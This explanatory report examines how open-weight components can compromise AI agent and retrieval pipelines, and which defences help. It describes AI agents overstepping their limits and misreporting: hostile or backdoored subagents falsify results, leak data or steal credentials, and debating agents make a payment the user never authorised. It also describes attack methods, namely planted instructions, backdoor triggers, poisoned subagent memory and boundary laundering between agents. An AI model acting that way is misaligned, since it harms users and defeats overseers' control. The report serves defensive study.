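In May 2026, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, looked at how a compromise spreads when an agent creates subagents. They studied OpenClaw, which can give a new subagent a full copy of its parent's context. If *m*(parent) is the parent's memory when it creates the child, then

*m*(child) = *m*(parent)

so any malicious instruction in the parent's memory passes to the child as well. If the parent later deletes the instruction, the child keeps its copy.

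In one demonstration, the researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a certain file whenever a particular word appeared. They then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. When a message to the subagent contained the word, the subagent read the file too, although nobody had given it that rule directly.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated four weaknesses: copied memory, excessive access to tools, out-of-date information and the power to shut down other subagents. They reproduced these weaknesses with five more models, including the closed GPT-5.2-Codex, and concluded that the harness was at fault rather than any one model. They did not report success rates. Two other harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed because they start each subagent with narrower instructions.

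In these demonstrations, the compromise mostly passes from orchestrator to subagent, but the same design would also help a hostile subagent. A tampered subagent that received the full conversation could read confidential details its task did not require. If it also had command-line access, it could act on those details without having to persuade the orchestrator.

### Orchestrators that refused

Some orchestrators did stop an attack. In one test by Mao and colleagues, a user asked GPT-5.6-Luna to install an untrusted archive. In OpenCode, two subagents inspected it first and found that it could send data to an outside service, so GPT-5.6-Luna refused to install it. In Pi, the same orchestrator had the archive installed before any agent inspected it. It later made sure the dangerous functions were inactive, but left the archive in place.

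Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text in OMNI-LEAK as suspicious, but it did leak data, once in 78 to 500 queries, when Naik and colleagues removed the email subagent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into a public table. They suggest that its training may have taught it to distrust unfamiliar email addresses in particular.

### What this means for a tampered open-weight subagent

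None of these four studies tested a backdoored checkpoint as a subagent. The hostile subagents were ordinary models, many of them closed, that had received a hostile role or read injected text. Mao and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot change the models. The evidence therefore shows how orchestrators handle bad reports and actions, whatever their cause, but not how often a tampered model would produce them.

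A closed orchestrator that acts on a bad report from an instructed subagent would probably act on the same report from a backdoored one, since it has no obvious reason to reject it. Rewording could hide the attacker's intent in either case. A backdoored subagent might also act before the orchestrator reads any report, as subagent A did with the phone number.

In some ways, a backdoored model could be harder to handle than the subagents in these tests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that one backdoored model compromises every agent that runs on it. When Mao and colleagues ran four copies of one model, they gave only one the hostile instruction, so the others could still object. If a company ran its worker and its checker on the same backdoored model, the trigger might reach both, and the checker might approve the harmful work.

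The displayed identity could also help the attacker. A tampered copy of a well-known model might appear to the orchestrator under the original's name and with the original maker's description. In the label experiments, someone had to swap the names, but here the company would unknowingly give the tampered copy the wrong name when it set up the subagent.

Other differences favor the defender. An orchestrator might drop the trigger when it rewrites the user's task, just as a search agent might when it rewords its queries. It might also give the subagent a job with no permissions useful to an attacker. Nobody has measured how often either would happen with a current closed orchestrator.

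## Checking an open component before deployment

A company's best chance to catch a tampered subagent carrying the original model's name is before deployment. For any downloaded model, it can check whether the file is the one its maker published, whether the file is safe to load, and whether the model behaves as its maker claims. It needs to check all three because a genuine file can contain a backdoor, and an impostor's file can load safely.

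### Confirming where a file came from

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing even one model parameter changes the fingerprint, so a company can hash its download and compare the result with the value the maker published.

This comparison depends on where the published value came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash next to it as well. A digital signature solves this problem. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key:

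valid = verify(public key, hash(file), signature)

An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file, but the company still has to get the maker's real public key from a source it trusts.

CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition for AI security, presents signing as a way to build trust between model producers and users. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so.

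A signature covers one exact file, which limits its use for open components. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its parameters, so the original maker's signature no longer matches. If the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed bge-m3, the signature would not verify any of the 355 fine-tunes or 67 quantised versions that Dai and colleagues counted. The maker of a variant could sign it, but an attacker who publishes a backdoored model under their own name can sign it too.

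Nor does a maker's signature rule out a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, like those in Zhang's experiments.

### Loading the file safely

Microsoft (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker who puts malware in a model file may be able to run code on the victim's computer as soon as the model loads. Files in Python's pickle format carry this risk because they can contain instructions that run during loading. The newer safetensors format stores only the parameters and a plain description of them. A company can require a format like this and scan each download for malware.

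A file can still contain something harmful that stays inactive during loading. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models. The main campaign hid a remote-control program for Windows inside GGUF files. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack the program.

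Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. The five were downloaded 2,428 times in total, though not everyone who downloaded them will have run the malware. The scan also doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights. The later change to the template is a good reason for companies to record the hash of the version they tested and to repeat their checks before accepting an update.

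### Listing what went into a model

A component inventory for a model can list the base model, the fine-tuning data, any adapters, the chat template and the hash of each file. Knowing who published a model does not necessarily tell a buyer everything that went into it. Cisco (2026) suggests that buyers could require such an inventory, called a model bill of materials, and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk.

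Suppose the shop uses a Korean version of bge-m3, and someone later discovers that a popular Korean training set was poisoned. An entry that lists the encoder's training data would let the shop see immediately whether it was affected, while the uploader's name alone would be of little help. But the shop would be relying on the uploader's list being complete and honest.

Software can check part of that list. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' settings, then their weights and other features if necessary, and scores how likely they are to share an origin. This could expose an uploader who lied about the base model, but not a backdoor, because a tampered copy is also a close relative of the original. The memory attack by Fogel and colleagues, for example, changed only 0.019% of the parameters.

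| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the published fingerprint | An attacker may have replaced both |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this exact file | The signer may have added a backdoor, or signed one unknowingly |
| Safe format and malware scan | Loading the file should not run hidden code, and the scanner recognised no malware | The weights or the chat template may cause harmful behavior |
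| Inventory | The supplier has declared the model's ingredients | The list may be false or incomplete |
| Behavior test | The model behaved well on the inputs tested | An untested input may contain the trigger |

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published jointly in October. Markovic reports that the guidance has five categories of risk: bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection and human-AI interaction. These categories contain 30 narrower types.

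Several of these categories apply even if nobody has tampered with the model, since it can still give biased answers or encourage users to rely on it too much. A company using the list to check an encoder in a RAG pipeline would probably concentrate on cybersecurity and data protection, and would still need to trace how a fault in the encoder could reach the closed model.

The advice most relevant to tampering is to "establish provenance before behavior". Companies should first use signatures to confirm that they have the published file, then test what it does, because testing cannot establish which file they have. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk. This would probably apply to many of the fine-tuned and quantised models that developers use.

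This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file the company tested. The test is still necessary after the company confirms the file's origin. According to the guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A builder who measured only accuracy would miss that change, which can occur even in a validly signed file from an honest maker.

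### Scanning a language model for backdoors

An ordinary behavior test is unlikely to include a trigger that the tester doesn't know. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. The defender needs the model's files and enough computing power to run it, but not a clean copy, training data or knowledge of the trigger.

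The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some of these may reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
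3. It scores pieces of those strings by their effect on the model and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and flags the model if the behavior changes sharply.

The scoring combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input influences the rest. In a backdoored model, the prompt tends to pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another signal is how far the output departs from the model's normal reply. The remaining one is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word:

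H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible word. If a model is choosing among four equally likely words, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one word to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A backdoor that always produces the same text causes a large drop like this. The drop is smaller for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, because there are many ways to write it.

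Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed text and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a reasonable chance of passing all 13:

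0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on models with the fixed-text backdoor. BAIT works only on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and ICLScan requires the defender to know what the backdoor does.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
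| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the two earlier methods did worse in it than their developers had reported, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because partial versions often activate it too. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. When the scanner missed a fixed-text backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger among the leaked strings or ranked it outside the top ten. In these cases, the candidates it tried had almost no effect on the model's behavior, so a lower alarm threshold would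 not have helped.

### Backdoors outside the scanner's range

A defender can search for candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but the last step requires a way to recognise bad behavior. The researchers used one score for repeated text and another for insecure code, and they say others could design scores for other behaviors. A company worried about stolen credentials would need a score that recognises suspicious tool calls, and the published detection rates do not cover that case.

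Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed triggers and left out those that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a particular way of discussing a certain kind of topic. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, not the whole scanner, but a scanner that starts from leaked text would have had almost no relevant text to use.

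The scanner has also not been tested on models as large as the 176-billion-parameter Qwen model that Fogel and colleagues altered, which is more than twelve times the size of the largest model tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result and a valuable layer of protection, but concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also does not inspect an agent's external memory or the state of its harness, and a scan of the weights would not cover a backdoor in the chat template.

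Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model (fingerprinting), and that nobody has yet tried it on multimodal models. The scanner works on GPT-style language models, so a builder could not use it unmodified on a retriever's encoder or on CLIP.

In 2024, Anthropic reported a higher figure for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Its probes had an AUROC above 99% on its own backdoored test models, and it could build one from a single pair of generic questions and answers, without using the trigger. But a probe can recognise a triggered prompt only when one arrives. A builder who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of including it in a test before deployment, so a probe seems more useful for monitoring a model in operation. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that need prompts which activate the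 backdoor.

### Screening adapters

Companies also download LoRA adapters, the small files of changes that Chen and colleagues used for the backdoor in RAGLeak. An adapter leaves the original table of weights W alone and stores two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a typical size, stores 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for the same matrix, or less than 1% as many. This makes an adapter much easier to examine than a whole model.

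CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting LoRA backdoors in models before deployment. An academic paper, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), describes a method that examines the adapter's weights without running the model. The defender doesn't need the trigger, test prompts or training data, but does need to know what normal adapters look like.

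The method uses singular values, which measure how strongly an adapter changes the model in each of several independent directions. One useful statistic is the largest value's share of the total. For a made-up adapter with singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the share is 4/10, or 40%. For another with values of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 90%. If nearly all known clean adapters had shares around 40%, the second adapter would deserve a closer look.

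*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* combines statistics of this kind and evaluates the method on 500 adapters. It presents the method as a way to screen thousands of files on a public site, where running every model would be impractical. An unusual pattern is only indirect evidence of a backdoor, because a harmless adapter for a narrow task might look strange too. The statistics also don't show what a suspicious adapter would do.

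### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could also skip detection and try to clean every model. Ordinary further training is unreliable for this, as the experiments on tampered retrievers and generators showed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a more specialised method, in which the defender trains a known backdoor into the model and then trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping that any unknown backdoor disappears as well.

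The defender needs the weights, the means to fine-tune the model, and training data, which they can make themselves. They don't need to know the original trigger or what it does. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments with one open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent in banking, office and everyday tasks. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor after the defender added the known one.

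| Outcome for the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | About 56% |
| Its trigger now set off the defender's planted action | 19% |
| Still worked | 15% |
| Partly survived | 10% |

Adding a known backdoor alone is therefore not a sufficient defence. The later training removed almost all the surviving backdoors, but how well it worked depended on what the model learned to do. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when it learned to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action.

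The original backdoor never survived intact when its trigger and the defender's were of the same general type, such as when both were based on location. A defender who knows nothing about the original can match its type only by luck. The method also worked less well on models with several backdoors, where adding a known one erased only about 36% of the originals. Training the model to ignore one of the original backdoors cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases, so a model may still have others after a company finds and removes one.

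Huang and colleagues studied backdoor removal and report no detection or false-alarm rate. A defender who follows their procedure doesn't learn whether the model ever had a backdoor or whether the treatment worked. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. After successful cleaning, the model's replies were normal again, but the researchers still found traces of the original trigger inside it. It is unclear whether such traces could cause harm.

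Training the model to carry on with the task also reduced its success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points, and the unmodified model completed only 50% to 69% of them. The cleaned model is a new file that the maker's signature doesn't cover, so the company has to record a new hash and test it again. Nobody yet knows whether the results extend to larger models or other agent software.

### How much to rely on a scan

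One view is that scanning is worthwhile because it stops careless attackers. ProjectDiscovery built its credential-stealing model for less than $50, so an attacker needs little skill or money, and many may copy published methods. The five malicious files Düzgün found suggest that some real attackers leave signs a scan can detect. But those files don't show how many other attackers avoided detection by being more careful.

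A public site that scanned its models could protect every company that downloads them, but it would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a site scans 100,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors of a kind the Microsoft scanner can find. At the detection rate for fixed-text backdoors, it would catch about 9. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. The 10 and the 1% are invented, and a test on 13 clean models can't establish a false-alarm rate that low. The Microsoft scanner reports the suspected trigger, which helps because an analyst can try it on a flagged model and see what the model does.

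The opposing view is that builders should design a pipeline as if scanning had failed. In a July draft on AI security policy, Educated Guesswork (2026) warns that local models from untrusted sources may behave maliciously, and that nobody knows how to eliminate the risk of misbehavior entirely. *SilentCall* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an open-weight agent send out credentials. Its defences inspect the agent's tool calls instead of its weights, so they could work even if the model had passed every earlier check.

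A company can do both, and the two views conflict mainly over what a clean scan should permit. If the shop's developers let a new coding model run commands without approval because it passed the Microsoft scanner, they would be relying on a detection rate that researchers measured for other behaviors. The stronger case is for scanning language models when scanning is affordable but giving them no extra access for passing. There is no dependable test yet for the shop's encoder. The detectors that Xu and colleagues tried on a tampered retriever looked for triggered questions, so they would find little before customers started asking questions. Until a better test exists, the shop has to assume that a bad encoder could get through.

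## Where trust boundaries and filters should sit

If a bad encoder can get past every check before installation, a company also needs checks in the running pipeline. In the document assistant, which passes text from an open-weight retriever to a closed model with an email tool, the company could place a check at five points:

- On the input to the open component, it can screen employees' questions and every document that enters the store.
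- Between the open component and the closed model, it can inspect the retrieved passages.
- Inside the closed model's own judgement, it can instruct the model to question what it reads.
- On the final output, it can have a person or another model review the answer.
- On actions, it can use ordinary software to decide whether an email may go out and who may receive it.

### Which checks could detect which attacks

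The table shows whether signs of the attacks from earlier sections appear at each of these points. "Yes" means that a recognisable sign appears, and "partly" means that the sign is weak or indirect. The entries are inferences from how each attack works, not detection rates. For the altered photo, "input" means the input to the closed model, because the victim's pipeline may have no open component.

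| Attack | Input | Between components | Closed model's judgement | Final output | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction and false passages (Dai and colleagues) | Yes, when the texts enter the store | Yes, the instruction is among the passages | Partly, the instruction discourages checking | Partly, a reviewer needs another source | No, only the answer changes |
| Withheld evidence (Xu and colleagues) | Partly, the trigger may be a common word | Partly, the passages are genuine but irrelevant | Partly, the model may notice that nothing answers the question | Partly, the answer lacks support | Partly, the agent may search more than usual |
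| Altered photo (Jia and colleagues) | Yes, in the pixels | – | No, the changes mislead the model's own encoder | Yes, if the reviewer has the photo | Partly, a rule can demand more evidence before a refund |
| Leak through a tampered generator (Chen and colleagues) | Partly, through the trigger | No, the passages are genuine | Only if the company adds a closed auditor | Yes, the answer does not fit the question | No, the generator had no tools |
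| Credential theft by a coding model (ProjectDiscovery) | Partly, through the trigger | – | Only if the company adds a closed reviewer | No, the command has already run | Yes, before the command runs |
| Altered chat template (Fogel and colleagues) | No, the template adds the instruction later | – | Only if the company adds a closed reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer reads the finished files | Yes, when the agent writes the file |
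| Hostile subagent (Mao and colleagues) | Partly, some tasks included a poisoned file | Yes, in the subagent's report | Partly, if another subagent contradicts it | Partly, a false detail may look normal | Yes, if software enforces the subagent's permissions |

A filter on retrieved passages is well placed to catch an injected instruction. In the DisarmRAG tests, the two main retrievers each returned the planted instruction among their five texts for at least 96% of the targeted questions. Recognising the instruction was harder, because the attacker had written it in fluent English.

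That filter would not help with withheld evidence, because every passage it checks is genuine. The company needs something to compare the passages with, such as the results of a separate word-matching search. If the tampered retriever dropped the warranty terms from the results for a broken laptop, a word search for "warranty" might still find them. Two search methods often disagree even when neither has been tampered with, so when they do, it is safer to give the closed model both sets of results than to raise an alarm.

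An altered photo produces an ordinary sentence about a cracked screen, so a text filter would find nothing suspicious. Pixel filters helped only somewhat in tests by Jia and colleagues. A shop could protect itself better by inspecting the returned laptop before paying a refund.

Leaked data is easier to catch at the output, as the GPT-5.5 auditor did in the RAGLeak tests.

### What happened when researchers chained filters

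A company could put filters at several of these points. Some antivirus research measures how a chain of filters performs under attack. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage detector and attacked it with altered malware. The detector contains no language model, so its detection rates do not carry over to a document assistant, but the study shows how an early filter affects later ones.

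1. The signature stage compares each file with 236 patterns from known malware and with a list of 2,648 known Windows files. A match settles the verdict.
2. The static stage uses a trained model to estimate the probability *p* that the file is malware, without running it.
3. The dynamic stage runs the file in an emulator, and another model judges how it behaves.

Emulation is slow, so most versions of the detector let the static stage settle the clear cases. They use a threshold δ:

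benign if *p* ≤ δ

malware if *p* ≥ 1 − δ

otherwise, send the file to the dynamic stage

The largest δ in the study was about 0.037, and a middle value was about 0.003. If the static model gives a file a probability of 0.01, the middle setting sends it to the emulator, but the largest setting clears it immediately. With a large δ, an attacker who fools the static model may never have to evade the last stage.

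Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions. In the standard version, the emulator ran every file that the first two stages had neither recognised nor flagged. That version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. The version fastest to train used the largest δ and trained its dynamic model on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. It still caught about 96% of unaltered malware and raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless files.

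The standard version was the most robust, or tied for it, against nearly every kind of attacker. The fast version looks better on speed and accuracy alone, but under attack its dynamic stage stopped almost nothing that got past the first two stages. A version trained in the same economical way but with the middle δ was a compromise, with a detection rate under attack averaging less than 10% below the standard version's.

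The table shows how much the signature stage contributed to the standard version's defence at each of the four levels of attacker knowledge the researchers defined.

| What the attacker knows | Share of attacks the signature stage stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector's components, so the attacker practises on a surrogate | About 75% |
| The signatures | About 25% |
| The static model | About 75% |
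| The signatures and the static model | About 25% |

The filter that needed the fewest resources was very effective until attackers learned its contents. If a company screens passages with a published rule set or an open-weight detector, every attacker has that knowledge from the start. Dai and colleagues similarly got past TrustRAG by adapting their attack to it.

An early stage can also help when it catches nothing, by changing the input in a way that weakens the attack before it reaches the next component. Ponte and colleagues cite earlier work for this effect, including some of their own, but did not measure it in this study. This effect may explain why rewording questions before retrieval slightly weakened DisarmRAG.

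Even unsuccessful attacks slowed the malware detector, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator. A document assistant that sends every doubtful answer to an expensive closed auditor could have the same problem. The study's attacks targeted only the first two stages, so the researchers expect their figures to overstate robustness.

### Separating the plan from the data

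A pipeline can also limit what an attack achieves without detecting it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs and applies them to ten example products, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineering agent.

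| Design | How it works | What remains possible or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The product can do only what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | False data can change the contents of an email that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious file can get itself marked as relevant |
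| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | The text can still distort what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | False data can still pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Harmful text in the retrieved documents remains |

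The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks the document assistant to email them a summary of the returns policy. In CaMeL, a planning model reads only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It then writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

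```
passages = search("returns policy")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this", passages)
send_email(to=employee, body=summary)
```

The planning model never reads the passages, and the reading model, which does, has no tools. An instruction in a passage to copy the email to an outsider cannot add a step to a program that already exists. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so it can also enforce policies, such as sending text from a confidential document only to people who may read that document.

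### How CaMeL performed with several agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports that these protections can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In the demonstration, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three agents ran on GPT-5.2. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

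The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

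Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner may read, and data, which the program can pass along but the planner cannot read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates work to specialised subagents. Each model faced 949 attacks in each set-up, and the table shows how many succeeded.

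| Model in every role | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, and the rest all succeeded through boundary laundering. The 0.5% attack success rate probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attackers did not design their texts to exploit that weakness.

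On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent also lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these two drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so with multi-CaMeL they completed about 14 fewer tasks in every 100.

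Most of the failures happened because the planner has to commit to a program before seeing the data. When a CaMeL agent finds a reference to another document, for example, it can open that document only if its program allowed for it, whereas an ordinary agent can always try.

On these numbers, CaMeL looks like a poor trade for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the 0% attack success rate as evidence of general resistance. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every frontier model. Losing 14 tasks in 100 may be worthwhile for an assistant that can send confidential documents outside the company, but it would be hard to justify for one that only answers questions about canteen menus.

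When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in every agent of the system targeted by the OMNI-LEAK attack, the attack failed in all five trials. However, the interpreter in their current software can miss cases in which a value depends indirectly on untrusted data, and may then treat that value as trusted.

### Why these designs do not repair the evidence

If the retriever returned a false warranty policy to the document assistant, the program above would still summarise it accurately and email the summary to the right employee. Every step would follow the plan, but the employee would receive false information. DisarmRAG needs no forbidden action, because its goal is a wrong answer. The planted instruction not to check the passages could still influence the reading model, which has no tools but writes the summary.

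Attackers can also change what an agent does by planting misleading data instead of commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks, which succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. Separating planning from reading, as CaMeL does, cut the rate to 25.0%. Some attacks still worked because the reading model could extract wrong values and pass them to the program. A basic set of policies on where data may flow lowered the rate only to 23.1%.

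The strictest version of CaMeL also tracked indirect dependencies and reduced the rate to zero by keeping untrusted values out of protected actions and the final answer. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real products. In a document assistant, every useful answer depends on retrieved text, so a policy this strict could block almost every answer if the company classes its document store as untrusted, while classing the store as trusted would let a false document through.

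Untrusted data can also affect which of the program's existing steps run. Suppose the shop's program rejects a claim if the warranty has expired and approves it otherwise. A false expiry date could make the program reject a valid claim without adding a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of the plan.

Missing evidence is harder to handle than false evidence, because there is no false value to label. Some failures on AssetOpsBench involved missing evidence without any attacker. A subagent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The orchestrator's program had no step to compare the result with the request, so it continued. An attacker could cause the same error by making a retriever omit the right document.

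### Comparing and tracing agents

If several agents do the same job, a pipeline can compare their answers, which may reveal a false one. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, November 2026) describes a method for this. A group of *m* agents answers the same subtask, and the company assumes that at most *f* of them are malicious. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. Each answer's score is the sum of its cosine similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it, and the pipeline picks the answer with the highest score.

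With five agents, one of them malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its two closest neighbours. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.4 to the false one, each honest answer scores 1.8 and the false one scores 0.8. But if three of the five agents run the same backdoored checkpoint and give nearly identical false answers, with a similarity of 0.95, each false answer scores 1.9. The two honest answers each score 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so a false answer wins.

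In the tests, two of the ten agents answering each subtask were malicious. When a manager model only summarised the ten answers to questions about news, attackers who knew little about the system made the final answer wrong 61% of the time. The similarity rule reduced the attackers' success rate to almost zero, even when they knew the rule and could read the honest answers.

Those ten agents ran on a random mix of six models, three closed and three open-weight, so they were less likely to share a fault than ten copies of one checkpoint. Running ten agents for each subtask would also be expensive. And if all ten used the same tampered retriever, they could give the same wrong answer even if none of them was compromised.

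*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that debate their answers. A poisoned document made debating agents answer wrongly only 74% as often as a single agent. But debate made some unauthorised actions more common. When an injected instruction asked for a file outside the task, unauthorised reading or writing happened 1.93 times as often as with a single agent. In one case, the user had authorised only a change of address, but debating agents given injected text made a payment. A single agent given the same text did not. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the results are a reason to let agents debate an action without giving each of them the tools to carry it out.

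*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) helps companies find out which agent caused the harm. It studies teams of four agents, one of them malicious, that pass work along without an orchestrator. When the malicious agent took part and falsified an intermediate result, it spoiled 46% of the tasks that GPT-6.1-Sol otherwise got right, and 86% for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B.

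In their defence, every agent signs its message, and each message includes a hash of the one before:

messageᵢ = (work so far, remaining work, hash(messageᵢ₋₁))

signatureᵢ = sign(private keyᵢ, hash(messageᵢ))

Signing the messages prevents any agent from secretly rewriting an earlier one. After the task, an auditor checks the signatures, and GPT-6.1-Sol reads the record to decide which agent acted maliciously. Together, the two checks identified the malicious agent in 98% of attacks on average, and in 83% of attacks that falsified intermediate results.

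The auditing model was given the information that an attack had happened and that at most one agent was responsible, so a random guess among four agents would have been right 25% of the time. The results don't include a rate of false accusations in normal runs. Because the audit happens after the task has finished, its record could help a company decide which model to remove, but it would not undo an action such as sending an email.

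### Filters or restricted permissions

Permissions, such as a limit on who the assistant can email, work even if nobody recognises the attack. An attacker gains nothing by learning such a limit, whereas the malware detector's signatures lost most of their value once attackers knew them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection completely, because current language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It advised them to concentrate on limiting what a system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model. It suggested that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company cannot accept the remaining risk.

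The case for filters is that permissions only restrict actions, while many of the attacks in the table do harm through text. Restricting the email tool, for example, would not correct a false warranty term. Tight permissions also make an assistant less useful, as CaMeL's lost tasks show. A filter can often be added to an existing product without redesigning it, and its alerts may help the company notice an attack.

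Asking employees to approve each action falls somewhere between the two. It keeps the assistant flexible, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Approval is more likely to work if the company requires it only for rare and serious steps, such as sending a confidential file to a new recipient.

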